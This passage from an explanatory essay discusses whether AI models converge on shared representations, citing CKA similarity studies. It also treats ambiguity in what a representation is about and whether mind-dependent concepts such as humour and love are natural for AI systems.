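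Results from language models also suggest that shared design makes models alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to the models' shared design and data. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so high similarity alone can't show that two models have learned the same structure in it. Training could still create some shared concepts while making models less alike overall. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models of one design resembled one another more than they resembled a model of another design when compared by CKA, but not when compared by nearest neighbours. The study doesn't establish how much of the convergence is due to design.

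It can also be unclear what a shared representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from Fodor's work on the mind. Suppose part of a model becomes active when the input is a dog, but also when it is a horse in poor light. That part might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. If a second model responds in the same way, the two are aligned, but we still don't know which category they share. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the model uses the representation. If the model uses it to predict barking, for example, and does worse when the animal is a horse, that is a reason to count the response to the horse as a mistake.

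The evidence so far supports a modest form of convergence. Capable models often agree about broad categories and about which things are related, and learning from human descriptions only partly explains this agreement. To show that the world is the main cause, researchers would need to find the same concepts in accurate models that differ in data, design and goals at once.

### Concepts that depend on the minds that have them

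Some concepts seem to depend more on us than temperature does. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for people but less natural for AI systems, because these concepts depend on how a mind works. The objection matters to Wentworth's project, which aims to find human concepts inside an AI and use them to specify what the AI should do.

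As with money, an outsider could learn something about humour. If two audiences in different cities watch the same comedies, they will laugh at many of the same scenes, so an alien could use either audience to predict the other. What people find funny is therefore at least partly a natural latent between audiences. Similarly, Harwood notes that people have learnt to interpret the dances honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. But this took years of study by people who particularly wanted to understand bees.

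A mind may be able to learn a concept but not use it efficiently. A person can predict whether a new joke will make people laugh by noticing whether it seems funny, but an alien would have to model human reactions, perhaps in great detail. Wentworth's argument from efficiency is therefore weaker here than it is for gases, because the most efficient method for us depends on having a human mind. An alien that had little to do with people might never need the concept.

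New cases also bring back the disagreement between Alice and Bob. An alien's model of humour could match every laugh so far and still be wrong about jokes unlike any that people have heard. The commenter raised a similar problem about values, which people may revise as they learn more and reflect. Two models could fit everything people have called love so far, but differ on what people would call love after another century of thought. Past behaviour can't show which is right. People might have a better chance of predicting the answer than an alien, because they already have in them whatever would lead them to change their minds, but they can't be sure either.
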